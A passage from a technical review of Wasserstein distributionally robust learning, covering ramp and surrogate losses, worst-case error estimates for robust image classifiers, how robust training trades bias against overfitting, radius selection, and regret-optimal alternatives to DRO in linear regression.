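L is the ramp loss, the hinge loss capped at 1. The objective looks like the robust hinge loss from earlier, but the length of w in the penalty is now the Lagrange multiplier λ, and 1/‖w‖∗ is the distance within which a correctly classified point adds to the objective. A larger radius shortens w, so more distant points add to the objective. The labels still depend only on the direction of w and the relative size of the intercept c.

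The cap matters for points far on the wrong side of the boundary. The 0-1 loss counts a misclassified point as one error however far it is from the boundary, while the hinge loss keeps growing with distance and can pull the boundary towards the point. Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested this on simulated data with ten covariates and 10,000 training points. They flipped the labels of about 5%, 10% or 15% of the points and moved these points further from the true boundary. As the fraction rose, the hinge classifier's error on clean test data increased sharply, while the ramp classifier's changed much less. This is evidence of resistance to bad training data, but not to a shift after training. However, the ramp classifier's conditional value-at-risk on the test data was at least as high as the hinge classifier's.

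The cap makes the problem non-convex, so an optimizer could stop at a poor solution. In tests on separable data, a standard method reached the same solution from 20 random starting points once the training set was large enough. The required size ranged from about 800 points with five covariates to 12,800 with 40.

### Surrogate losses can rank classifiers wrongly

Most classifiers are trained on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Le and colleagues compare ranking classifiers by the worst-case value of a surrogate with ranking them by their worst-case error rates. They prove that the two rankings agree for every sample, radius and pair of classifiers only if the surrogate is the 0-1 loss, up to a positive multiple and a constant for each label. The result holds for Wasserstein distances of every order p. It rules out the cross-entropy, logistic,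 exponential and hinge losses, since they can all give different values to different correct predictions.

A surrogate loss can rank a classifier that is nearly always wrong above one that is always right. Suppose classifier A gets 99% of cases wrong by a margin of 0.001 and the rest right by a huge margin, while classifier B gets every case right by a margin of 0.001. The mean logistic loss, the surrogate here, is about 0.687 for A and 0.693 for B.

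Le and colleagues show that the same reversal can occur at every positive radius. For finite p, their proof uses a single data point. Classifier A is confidently right at that point and narrowly wrong at one other input, which is just close enough for the adversary to move nearly all the mass to it. Classifier B gives the same barely correct scores everywhere, so moving the data does not affect it. A's worst-case error can then be arbitrarily close to 100% while B's is zero, even though A has the lower worst-case surrogate loss.

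These results show that the conflict is possible but don't measure how often it occurs. The proofs allow any measurable scoring function, including ones that change at a single input, and a sample chosen to produce the conflict. They also compare arbitrary pairs of classifiers, and a surrogate that ranks some pairs wrongly may still have a minimizer with a low error rate if the model class is flexible enough. For linear classes, however, Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Ben-David and co-authors that the classifier with the lowest convex surrogate loss can have an error rate near one when another linear classifier has an error rate near zero.

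Logistic loss can misrank linear classifiers solely because their coefficient vectors differ in length. Shrinking the better classifier's coefficients almost to zero brings its loss close to log 2 without changing any predicted label, and a worse classifier with a well-chosen length can have a lower loss. Comparing robust surrogate losses therefore mixes differences in confidence with differences in the decision boundary, although only the boundary affects classification error.

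### Measuring the worst-case error of neural networks

The knapsack calculation gives the exact worst-case error if the distance from each point to the boundary is known. Those distances are hard to compute for a neural network, so Le and colleagues estimate them with a two-stage attack.

The attack starts from each correctly classified image and takes steps that raise the score of a rival label relative to the correct one. When the network first makes an error, the attack repeatedly halves the last step to find a point close to the decision boundary. It repeats this for several rival labels and keeps the nearest error it finds. A linear program then allocates the total budget across the images. It may split an image's mass between the original and perturbed versions, whereas earlier attacks move all of the mass to a single new point. Because the search may miss closer errors, the resulting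 accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy.

They tested 18 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of image classifiers: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet, three standard sets of labelled images. Perturbations used the ℓ∞ norm, with a radius of 8/255 of the pixel range for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the tested attacks found for four of the networks:

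| Network | Undisturbed | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, ordinary training | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, robust training | 92% | 67% | 35% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, robust training | 65% | 28% | 4% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18, robust training | 53% | 25% | 3% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same architecture, and the robust network is 2.3 percentage points less accurate on undisturbed images. The networks come from different projects with different training methods, so this difference can't be attributed to robustness alone. The robust network's accuracy also falls from 67% under a per-point budget (p = ∞) to 35% or less under an average budget (p = 2) of the same radius. High accuracy against per-point perturbations is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy under an average budget.

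Both stages of the attack contributed to the lower estimates. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an existing Wasserstein attack at p = 2 reduced accuracy to 46.7%. Adding more candidate points to that attack and optimizing the allocation of mass reduced it to 31.4%, and using the new search reduced it to 25.2%. Averaged over the networks for each data set, accuracy at p = 2 under the new search was 29.5% on CIFAR-10, 9.1% on CIFAR-100 and 17.7% on ImageNet, compared with 33.6%, 13.5% and 24.5% under the best alternative search with the same optimized allocation. At p = ∞, established attacks usually gave lower accuracies than the new search.

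Le and colleagues also looked for misranking among trained networks. They compared a ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks by estimating each network's worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy. They point to one of the eight that, on the full test set, had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at every order they plotted. They also found single images that the network with the lower cross-entropy got wrong and the other got right, even under attack. They chose those images because they showed the conflict, so only the full-test-set comparison gives any indication of how common misranking is, and it covers just eight pairs.

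## When a finite sample turns the cost into a gain

Most of the accuracy costs so far compare the robust model with the best possible one, which nobody can find from a finite sample. The practical alternative is ERM, which also misses the best model because it fits random features of the sample. A fitted model's excess risk is its standard risk minus the lowest standard risk in its class. With unlimited data, ERM's excess risk is zero and the robust model's is the accuracy cost. With limited data, both are usually positive, and the robust model's can be smaller.

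### How shrinking removes noise

Suppose a linear regression has d covariates of unit variance that are uncorrelated in the population and exactly uncorrelated in the sample of n observations. The noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the true coefficient vector has length S. Each least-squares coefficient then has error variance σ²/n, so ERM's average excess risk is dσ²/n. These errors also make the fitted vector too long, with an average squared length of S² + dσ²/n.

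Robust training at p = 2 with Euclidean perturbations shortens the least-squares vector θ̂ by a length ℓ that grows with the radius. Averaged over samples, a fixed ℓ changes the excess risk by

$$\ell^2-2\ell\,\frac{(d-1)\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\|\hat\theta\|_2}\Big].$$

The ℓ² term is the squared bias. The negative term is the noise that shrinking removes, and it follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal errors. For large n, the best radius is about (d − 1)σ/(nS), and the robust model does worse than ERM when the radius exceeds roughly twice that value.

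With n = 100 and σ = S = 1, the average excess risks are:

| Radius | 5 covariates | 50 covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

With five covariates, the best radius is about 0.04 and gives an excess risk only 3% lower than ERM's. With 50 covariates, the best radius is about 0.5 and the excess risk is a third lower than ERM's.

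This example has no shift, so the gain comes entirely from less overfitting. The best radius depends on the noise, the signal and the sample size. With five covariates and 10,000 observations, it would be about 0.0004. A radius chosen to protect against a faulty instrument would not shrink as the sample grows, because more data does not reduce the instrument's error.

Less variable coefficients do not always mean better predictions either. Blanchet and colleagues fitted least squares and a Wasserstein robust model to 1,000 simulated samples of 100 observations with two covariates. When the covariates had a correlation of 0.95 or −0.95, the robust coefficients varied much less between samples but were biased towards zero. At these correlations, each least-squares coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for uncorrelated covariates. The average excess risk of least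 squares is about 0.02 in both cases, because the extra variation lies in a combination of covariates that hardly affects predictions on undisturbed data. Most of the robust model's reduction in coefficient variation therefore does not improve its accuracy.

### How fast the radius should shrink

Blanchet and colleagues describe what happens as the sample grows and the number of covariates stays fixed. Their result covers p = 2, a smooth loss that is convex in the coefficients, and a unique best model θ₀. Their squared-distance budget δ = c/n is a radius of √(c/n) here, written below as ε = τ/√n. The robust coefficients then satisfy

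$$\sqrt n\,(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)\ \to\ Z-\tau H^{-1}\nabla g,$$

where Z is the normally distributed sampling error that ERM also has, H is the Hessian of the standard risk, and ∇g is the gradient of the sensitivity. The second term is the shift in the coefficients from the earlier small-radius calculation, now with a radius that depends on n.

The outcome depends on how quickly the radius shrinks:

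| Radius | Effect on the robust coefficients |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n^(−1/2) | Same convergence rate as ERM, with an added bias |
| Shrinks more slowly | Bias exceeds sampling error, so convergence is slower |
| Shrinks faster | No difference from ERM to leading order |

In the regression example, a radius of τ/√n gives an average excess risk of about (d + τ²)σ²/n for large n, compared with dσ²/n for ERM. Both fall as 1/n, but with five covariates and τ = 1 the robust model's excess risk is 20% higher. At n = 100, the increase in the table above is only about 4%, from 0.050 to 0.052, because shrinking still removes enough noise to offset most of the bias. As n grows, this noise reduction fades faster than the bias.

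The slower rates matter because an older method of setting the radius leads to them. That method makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, which requires a radius of order n^(−1/m) for data with m > 2 dimensions. Blanchet and colleagues point out that halving the error of the robust coefficients then takes 2^m times as many observations, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

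### Removing the bias

If the bias has a known formula, one can estimate it and add it back. Xie and Huo (2023), in *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning*, do this for p = 2, Euclidean perturbations, fixed labels and a radius of τ/√n. Their adjusted coefficients are

$$\theta_{\text{adj}}=\theta_\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,\hat H^{-1}\nabla\hat g(\theta_\varepsilon),$$

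with the Hessian and the sensitivity gradient estimated from the sample. They prove that the adjusted coefficients have no bias of order n^(−1/2) and the same asymptotic covariance as the unadjusted ones. The mean squared error of the coefficients is therefore lower in large samples.

The adjusted coefficients had lower mean squared error than those of the unadjusted robust model in every test. The tests covered logistic and linear regression with two covariates, sample sizes from 500 to 2,000 and τ between 1.5 and 3. They did not include a comparison with ERM, which is the more demanding benchmark.

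For linear regression, the adjustment turns out to undo the robust training. Let D̂ and v̂ be the sample averages of xxᵀ and xy, and let M be the robust model's mean squared training error. Setting the derivative of √M + ε‖θ‖₂ to zero and multiplying by √M D̂⁻¹ gives

$$\theta_\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{M}\,\hat D^{-1}\frac{\theta_\varepsilon}{\|\theta_\varepsilon\|_2}=\hat D^{-1}\hat v .$$

The left side is the adjusted estimator, in the simplified form that Xie and Huo derive for linear models, and the right side is ordinary least squares. For logistic regression, the adjusted coefficients match ERM's only to leading order, but this still removes the leading-order reduction in sensitivity. A modeller who wanted protection against a shift would lose it by making the adjustment.

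### Lam's limit

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proves that a broad class of modifications to ERM, including norm penalties and DRO, cannot improve the leading-order behaviour of its excess risk on unperturbed data. The result assumes a smooth problem, a fixed number of parameters and a tuning parameter that goes to zero as the sample grows.

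The proof considers how quickly the tuning parameter shrinks. If it shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the modified method behaves like ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias makes the method worse. That leaves a radius of τ/√n. With b = H⁻¹∇g and k = bᵀHb, n times the excess risk then tends to

$$\tfrac12 Z^\top HZ+\tfrac12\tau^2k-\tau\,b^\top HZ .$$

The first term is ERM's limit, and the second is a fixed increase. The third can be positive or negative, but Z and −Z are equally likely and give the same first term, so the third averages to zero given the first and only adds variability. The robust model's excess risk is therefore higher on average and more spread out. The average of any convex, non-decreasing function of the excess risk is at least as large as under ERM, so even a risk-averse modeller has no reason to switch.

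Lam proves the Wasserstein case only for p = 1 and losses convex in the data. The same argument works for p = 2 when the limit from Blanchet and colleagues holds. The comparison is inconclusive if k = 0, as in the earlier inventory example.

This seems to contradict the well-known fact that a well-chosen ridge penalty lowers the average error even in large samples. Lam explains that the improvement is real but of order 1/n², while ERM's excess risk is of order 1/n. The improvement requires a penalty of order 1/n, which matches the best radius in the regression example. At that penalty, the excess risk in any one sample changes by a random amount of order n^(−3/2), which is larger than the average gain.

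In the example with five covariates and n = 100, the robust model at its best radius beats ERM in only about 58% of samples, but with 50 covariates it does so in nearly all of them. A theorem that treats the dimension as fixed describes the five-covariate case well but is a poor description of the case with 50.

The theorem compares the methods on the distribution that produced the sample, so it does not establish how they perform after a shift. Lam does not present the result as a case against DRO in general.

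### When there are about as many covariates as observations

Aolaritei and colleagues let the number of covariates d and the sample size n grow together, with d/n fixed. Classical advice can then fail. For example, least squares is the best choice for normal errors when d stays fixed, but not always when d grows with n.

They study linear models with independent normal covariates of variance 1/d, independent noise and Euclidean perturbations with the responses fixed. They prove that the squared error of the coefficients divided by d, which here equals the excess risk under squared loss, converges to a fixed number even though the sample and the coefficients are random. Computing this number requires solving one minimax problem in four scalar variables at p = 1, or two problems with at most four each at p = 2. The exact result at p = 2 also requires d/n to stay below a limit. A modeller can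 then compare radii by solving these small problems for each radius, without simulating large data sets. They also report numerical evidence that the results hold for non-normal covariates.

Their radius is of order n^(−1/2) in distance units for both Wasserstein orders p, although their formula has n^(−p/2) because they leave out the final p-th root. The adversary is not weak at this radius, because a covariate vector whose entries have variance 1/d has a length of about 1 whatever the value of d. If each covariate has unit variance, the same radius becomes τ√(d/n), which does not shrink as the sample grows if d grows in proportion to n.

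Squared loss at p = 2 gives a case that one can calculate by hand, because every nonzero robust solution with a positive training error is also a ridge solution. Let the covariates have unit variance, and let the noise variance and the length of the true coefficient vector both be 1. With r = d/n below 1, standard large-sample formulas for ridge regression give

$$\text{ERM: }\ \frac{r}{1-r},\qquad \text{best robust model: }\ \frac{\sqrt{1+4r^2}-1}{2r}.$$

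| Covariates per observation | ERM's excess risk | Lowest robust excess risk | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The zero model has an excess risk of 1 here. ERM does no better when there are half as many covariates as observations, and when the ratio is 0.9 its excess risk is nine times the zero model's, while the robust model still recovers some of the signal. ERM does worse than in the earlier example with 50 covariates and 100 observations because random covariates are correlated by chance within the sample, which makes some combinations of coefficients very hard to estimate. Lam's theorem doesn't apply because the gain is of the same order as ERM's excess risk.

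If there are more covariates than observations, many coefficient vectors usually fit the training data perfectly. Stefansson and colleagues show that if the rows of the data matrix are linearly independent, then up to a threshold radius the robust linear model is the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The perturbation norm therefore determines which perfect fit the modeller gets. The threshold is the same for every order p above 2 and typically higher at p = 2. Any positive radius below it gives the same fit, which still reproduces all the noise in the training responses.

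### Error bounds for a given sample

The results so far describe limits or averages. Stefansson and colleagues instead bound the error for a particular sample, for linear regression with squared loss and any order p from 2 to infinity. They measure how far the fitted predictions are from the true signal at the training covariates:

$$\frac1n\|X(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)\|_2^2 .$$

Let e be the vector of noise terms in the responses, and let 1/p + 1/q = 1. If the radius satisfies

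$$\varepsilon>\frac{2\,\|X^\top e\|}{n^{1/p}\|e\|_q},$$

then the error is at most

$$6\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\|e\|_q}{n^{1/q}}\,\|\theta_0\|_*+2\varepsilon^2\|\theta_0\|_*^2 .$$

The condition on the radius ensures that the penalty outweighs the accidental correlation between the covariates and the noise, which is what ERM fits.

The required radius does not depend on the noise level, because doubling every noise term doubles both the numerator and the denominator of that condition. With normal noise and covariates no larger than B in absolute value, a radius ε equal to a constant times B√(log(d/γ)/n) is enough, where 4γ is the accepted probability of failure. The ordinary Lasso needs a penalty that grows with the noise level, so the modeller usually has to estimate that level. The robust objective at p = 2 does not require this estimate, because its equivalent penalty on the mean squared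 error grows with the size of the residuals.

With this radius, the error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2). Stefansson and colleagues obtain the faster rate 1/n for ℓ∞ perturbations if combinations that depend mainly on a few covariates keep some variation in the sample. The constant depends on how many true coefficients are nonzero. In their simulations, the error fell at the 1/n rate for ten independent covariates and at the slower rate for two correlated ones, with little difference between p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞.

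These upper bounds do not show that the robust model beats ERM, and they can be very loose. The simulation with independent covariates used ten covariates, uniform between −1 and 1, with five true coefficients of 3 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. At n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the formula requires a radius of at least 0.29. But at p = 2 with ℓ∞ perturbations, any radius above about 0.26 already sets every coefficient to zero. The guaranteed error is about 51, while the zero model's error is 15 and the average error of least squares is 0.0025.

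A smaller radius can satisfy the same condition. Because the required ratio does not depend on the noise level, a modeller can simulate normal noise many times, compute the ratio for the actual covariates and use its 95th percentile. In this example, that gives a radius of about 0.10.

### Choosing the radius

Blanchet and colleagues recommend using theory to choose a radius based on the coefficients instead of the whole distribution. For a given radius, they collect every coefficient vector that is optimal for at least one distribution in the ball. They then choose the smallest radius for which this set contains the true coefficients with, for example, 95% probability. For a sample of size n, this radius is of order n^(−1/2) regardless of the data's dimension.

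This approach also suits an adversary who cannot change the responses. Every distribution in the ball then has the same responses as the sample, so the ball never contains the true distribution when the response is continuous. But it can still contain a distribution for which the true coefficients are optimal.

For uncorrelated covariates of unit variance and Euclidean perturbations, their formula becomes

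$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{q_{0.95}}{n\,(1+S^2/\sigma^2)}},$$

where q₀.₉₅ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In the first example, with n = 100 and σ = S = 1, this gives a radius of 0.24 for five covariates and 0.58 for 50. The average excess risk rises from ERM's 0.050 to 0.087 in the first case and falls from 0.50 to 0.35 in the second. With few covariates, a radius that gives reliable coverage of the true coefficients can therefore be six times the most accurate one.

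Cross-validation fits the model at several radii on part of the data, measures the error on the rest, repeats this with different splits and picks the radius with the lowest estimated error. Blanchet and colleagues call it the most popular method in practice, but they warn that common versions, including leave-one-out, can select the wrong model even in large samples. They also question whether the usual five or so splits suit every sample size. Small gains are hard to detect too. With five covariates and 100 observations, the best radius lowers the standard risk by less than 0.002, well within the noise of the error estimates.

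Even perfect cross-validation would not reveal the shift budget, because the held-out observations come from the same distribution as the training observations and their average loss estimates only standard risk. If two hospitals have identical records and one is about to replace its laboratory equipment, cross-validation selects the same radius for both. As the records accumulate, that radius goes towards zero, even if the new equipment will measure every sample differently.

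Holding out whole hospitals or later years would add some real shifts to the test data. The selected radius would then reflect past shifts, which may not resemble the next one.

The remaining option is to set the radius using an estimate of how far the covariates could move, for example from calibration records or repeated measurements of the same patient. This budget does not depend on the sample size n. For small radii, the earlier calculation suggests multiplying the budget by the weight that the modeller gives the worst case, and training at that smaller radius.

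The sample size still influences how this protection affects accuracy on undisturbed data. In the first example, training at a radius of 0.3 with 50 covariates lowers the average excess risk on undisturbed data from ERM's 0.50 to 0.37, so the protection also improves accuracy. With five covariates, the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.12, and the modeller has to decide whether the expected shift justifies the increase.

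## When a real shift makes the cost worth paying

Minimizing worst-case risk limits how large the loss can get on any distribution in the ball. However, the data after deployment come from only one distribution, and the model with the lowest worst-case risk may have high regret on it, meaning that it does much worse than another model would have.

### Low worst-case risk with high regret

Suppose future data will come from one of two target distributions, each with a single covariate of variance 1. In the quiet target, the best coefficient is 1 and there is no noise. In the noisy target, the best coefficient is 0 and the noise variance is 4.

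| Coefficient | Risk, quiet target | Risk, noisy target | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

DRO over these two targets chooses a coefficient of 0. The noisy target has the larger risk at every coefficient in the table, so only its risk affects the choice. Compared with a coefficient of 0.5, choosing 0 lowers the largest risk from 4.25 to 4 but quadruples the largest regret. In *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, Nietert and Kuhn (2026) credit Agarwal and Zhang (2022) with showing, for general sets of distributions, that unequal irreducible risk can give DRO the larger regret.

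The same thing happens inside a Wasserstein ball. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) consider a newspaper seller who pays 0.1 per copy, sells each for 2 and cannot return unsold copies. The training data are 1,000 draws of demand from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the ball has order 2 and radius 10.

| Method | Copies ordered | Worst-case profit | Largest regret |
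|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimizing the largest regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

DRO protects against low demand, when profits are poor whatever the seller does. Compared with ERM, this raises the worst-case profit by 0.21 but also raises the largest regret by 2.75. Copies are cheap here, so most of the possible regret comes from running out, and minimizing the largest regret means ordering more than ERM does. With a higher purchase price, it can mean ordering less.

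### What determines regret in linear regression

Nietert and Kuhn study regret for least squares with p covariates and m responses. An adversary picks a source distribution and a target distribution whose order-2 Wasserstein distance is at most ε. It can move the responses as well as the covariates. The modeller fits a coefficient matrix Θ using only the source, and regret is measured on the target. They first assume that the modeller has unlimited data.

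Let Θ₀ be the best coefficient matrix for a given distribution, D the second-moment matrix of its covariates, and Σ that of its residuals. Nietert and Kuhn prove that for small ε the lowest attainable worst-case regret around this distribution is κε² to leading order, where

$$\kappa=1+\lambda_{\max}\Big(\Theta_0\Theta_0^\top+\frac{\Sigma}{\lambda_{\min}(D)}\Big)$$

and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. They call κ the condition number. With a single response and noise variance σ², it is

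$$\kappa=1+\|\theta_0\|_2^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_{\min}(D)}.$$

The 1 comes from moving the responses, and the other two terms come from moving the covariates. The last term is large when some combination of covariates barely varies, because the adversary can then change the best coefficients a lot by aligning small covariate movements with the noise.

For two uncorrelated covariates of unit variance, with σ and ‖θ₀‖₂ both equal to 1, κ is 3. If the covariates have a correlation of 0.95, λ_min is 0.05 and κ is 22. With a shift of 0.05, the unavoidable worst-case regret is then about 0.055, compared with 0.0075 for the uncorrelated pair. Correlated covariates do little harm to ERM on unperturbed data, but they make its coefficients unreliable for a shifted target.

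Most accuracy costs in earlier sections are calculated for fixed responses. The leading constant is then κ − 1, which also follows from Fiechtner and Blanchet's expansion for general smooth losses.

### Small shifts give little reason to leave ERM

Nietert and Kuhn show that the worst-case regrets of ERM and DRO are both within a constant factor of κε² when ε is at most a quarter of √λ_min(D). This limit on ε is 0.25 for uncorrelated covariates of unit variance and about 0.06 for the pair with correlation 0.95.

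The constants still matter. In the earlier model y = x + r, x and r are independent with variance 1. If the adversary moves x by δ, the best coefficient on the target is, to first order, 1 + E[(r − x)δ]. Since r − x has standard deviation √2, this can be anywhere from 1 − 1.41ε to 1 + 1.41ε. The ERM coefficient is 1, so its regret is at most about 2ε². The DRO coefficient is about 1 − ε, so its regret is 0.17ε² if the best coefficient falls by 1.41ε, but 5.8ε² if it rises by 1.41ε, nearly three times ERM's largest regret.

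DRO therefore does better than ERM only when the shift lowers the best coefficient by more than half the radius. Independent noise in x lowers it by only about ε², which is why the robust model did worse than ERM under such noise in the earlier comparison.

Fiechtner and Blanchet prove a general version of this result for orders p strictly between 1 and infinity. If the loss is smooth and ERM has a unique solution with positive definite curvature, minimizing the worst-case regret moves the coefficients away from ERM by an amount that shrinks faster than the radius, whereas DRO usually moves them in proportion to the radius. The worst targets for ERM come in opposite pairs, so moving the coefficients towards the best model for one target moves them away from the best model for its opposite.

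ERM minimizes the worst-case regret at every radius if the loss is jointly quadratic in the parameters and the data and p is at least 2. Estimating a mean with the loss (θ − z)² is an example. An adversary can raise or lower the mean by ε, and the sample mean lies halfway between these extremes at any radius. Nietert and Kuhn point out that linear regression is not covered. Its loss (y − θx)² contains θ²x², which has degree four in the parameter and the data together, so the adversary can change both where the risk has its minimum and how steeply it rises from there. At larger radii, opposite perturbations then no longer balance.

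When ERM has several solutions, minimizing the worst-case regret selects among them. In the thermometer example with a noisy response, any weights that sum to 1 fit equally well. If perturbations are Euclidean and the length of the coefficient vector is capped, Fiechtner and Blanchet's result implies that minimizing the worst-case regret selects the average, because the average lies at the centre of the allowed solutions.

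Without the cap, regret is misleading. The adversary can add a tiny multiple of the response noise to one thermometer's reading, and a model with a huge coefficient on the difference between the readings then predicts perfectly. Because regret is measured against that model, which nobody would use, every fixed model has a regret close to the full noise variance, even when the shift is vanishingly small.

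### Larger shifts can ruin ERM

At any fixed radius, ERM's regret can be arbitrarily large even when κ is small. Nietert and Kuhn prove this with a target whose responses are all zero and a source in which one covariate barely varies but is still correlated with a response.

Shifting only the covariates can make ERM's regret arbitrarily large. Suppose that in the target distribution, x has standard deviation 0.5 and y has variance 1 and is independent of x. An adversary with a radius of 0.51 can replace x in the source with 0.01y. ERM then fits a coefficient of 100, and its regret on the target is (100 × 0.5)² = 2,500. Replacing x with 0.001y instead raises the regret to 250,000. DRO with the same radius sets the coefficient to zero, which is the best choice for this target.

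How well DRO does in general depends on the number of responses and how the noise is spread among them. The relevant quantity is the effective rank of the residuals, their total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. It is 100 for 100 responses with equal, independent noise and close to 1 when one response has nearly all the noise. With r for the effective rank, Nietert and Kuhn bound DRO's worst-case regret by a constant times

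$$\Big(\sqrt{\min\{p,r\}}\,(\kappa-1)+\sqrt{r(\kappa-1)}+\kappa\Big)\varepsilon^2 .$$

If the effective rank r is small, as it is in every regression with one or a few responses, this is of order κε², the best rate possible. But r can be as large as the number of responses, m. If κ is at least 2 and there are at least as many covariates as responses, DRO's regret can exceed the best rate by a factor of order √m.

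This loss resembles the example with two targets. The adversary concentrates its budget on poor predictions, so noise in many responses can draw that budget away from a coefficient that is badly wrong for the target. The noise cancels out of the regret but still affects which model DRO selects.

### Two alternatives to DRO

Nietert and Kuhn propose two methods whose worst-case regret is of order κε² at every radius and for any number of responses. *Minimax regret optimization* chooses the coefficients with the lowest worst-case regret over the ball. *Spectral-norm regularization* minimizes

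$$\mathbb{E}\|y-\Theta x\|_2^2+\varepsilon^2\|\Theta\|_{\mathrm{op}}^2,$$

where the operator norm ‖Θ‖_op is the largest change in the predictions per unit of covariate movement.

Both guarantees use a bound on how much regret can change between nearby distributions. For a fixed Θ, the square root of the regret changes by at most (2√κ + ‖Θ‖_op) times the distance between them. For the model that is best on the target, the regret on another distribution is at most 4κ times the squared distance from the target. Every distribution in the source ball is within 2ε of the target, so this model's regret is at most 16κε² throughout the ball. Minimax regret optimization minimizes the worst-case regret over the ball, which includes the target, so its regret on the target is also at most 16κε².

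Spectral-norm regularization keeps both source regret and the operator norm small. Together, these guarantee that target regret is at most 36κε².

These constants are loose. With κ = 3 and a radius of 0.1, the two bounds are 0.48 and 1.08. In the one-response example with κ = 3, the zero model has a regret of 1 on undisturbed data.

For a single response, spectral-norm regularization is ridge regression with weight ε², the same estimator that Dohmatob and Scetbon use. DRO's equivalent ridge weight is proportional to ε, so DRO shrinks the coefficients much more at small radii. In the one-covariate model at a radius of 0.1, the ridge coefficient is 0.99 and its accuracy cost is 0.0001, compared with 0.90 and 0.010 for DRO. A modeller can therefore use ridge to guard against ERM's extreme failures while losing much less accuracy than with DRO.

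The penalized problem is also easier to solve, using an algorithm that repeats a standard matrix decomposition. Minimax regret optimization is harder because regret is convex in the second moments that the adversary maximizes over, but Nietert and Kuhn find an exact convex reformulation. Their guarantees extend to finite samples if sampling error is small relative to the shift. For light-tailed data with one response, the required sample size grows roughly as the number of variables times 1 + σ²/ε².

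### How the methods compare in simulations

Nietert and Kuhn's main simulation has m covariates and m responses, with m between 10 and 200. Each response equals its own covariate plus noise of variance 1, except the first, which has no noise. The first covariate appears at m^(−1/4) times its true size in the training data and at its true size in the target. The shift is within a radius of 1, and κ is 3 for every m.

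ERM compensates for the shrunken covariate with a coefficient of m^(1/4), which is far too large on the target. With unlimited data, their formulas give these regrets at a radius of 1 (the DRO values were calculated here from their dual formula):

| Covariates and responses | ERM | DRO | Spectral-norm regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2.75 | 3.21 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 7.62 | 8.10 | 0.003 |

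DRO keeps ERM's inflated coefficient because the first response has no training error and the adversary gains more from the noisy responses. It also shrinks the other coefficients, which were already correct, so it does slightly worse than ERM. In the finite-sample runs, averaged over ten trials with 10m² observations each, DRO's regret grew roughly as √m, while the two alternatives' regret did not grow with dimension.

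The design suits spectral-norm regularization unusually well. The true diagonal coefficients all equal 1, so limiting the largest singular value removes the one inflated coefficient and barely changes the rest.

In a second test with m = 200, Nietert and Kuhn varied the training radius from 0.1 to 20 times the true budget. Spectral-norm regularization did best at radii below the budget, and minimax regret optimization did best at most larger radii. At very large radii, ERM beat all the robust methods.

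They also used network-traffic records from 268 Czech institutions, with 6,228 hourly observations, to predict bytes sent from packet counts. They created an artificial shift by halving the first packet count in the training data. Both alternatives again outperformed DRO and ERM as the number of responses grew, but by less than in the simulations. Nietert and Kuhn caution that these differences may not hold in every problem.

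### Setting a loss target instead of a radius

A modeller may find it easier to state a tolerable loss than a plausible distance. Robust satisficing uses that as its starting point. For a chosen loss level τ, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\ \text{ for every distribution } Q,$$

where P̂ is the training sample. The constant k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above τ as the data move away from the sample. For the hinge and logistic losses with fixed labels, the duality argument from earlier reduces the problem to a simple rule: among models with a training loss of at most τ, choose the one with the smallest dual norm.

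Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare ERM, DRO and robust satisficing by regret on a target at Wasserstein distance w of order 1 from the source. They assume bounded data, a bounded loss, and a loss that changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data. Let h be the amount by which τ exceeds the lowest training loss. Their upper bounds share a sampling error of order n^(−1/2) and the difference between the lowest attainable risks on the source and the target. The remaining terms are:

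| Method | Effect of the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Lw | 0 |
| DRO at radius ε | L·max(w − ε, 0) | Rise in the best source model's worst-case risk |
| Robust satisficing | kw | h |

The DRO bound counts only the part of the shift beyond the radius, while the robust satisficing bound grows with the shift at rate k, which is never above L. But the DRO bound is not always lower than ERM's. If the best source model is as sensitive as any in the class, its worst-case risk can exceed its source risk by Lε, which cancels the reduction for shifts beyond the radius.

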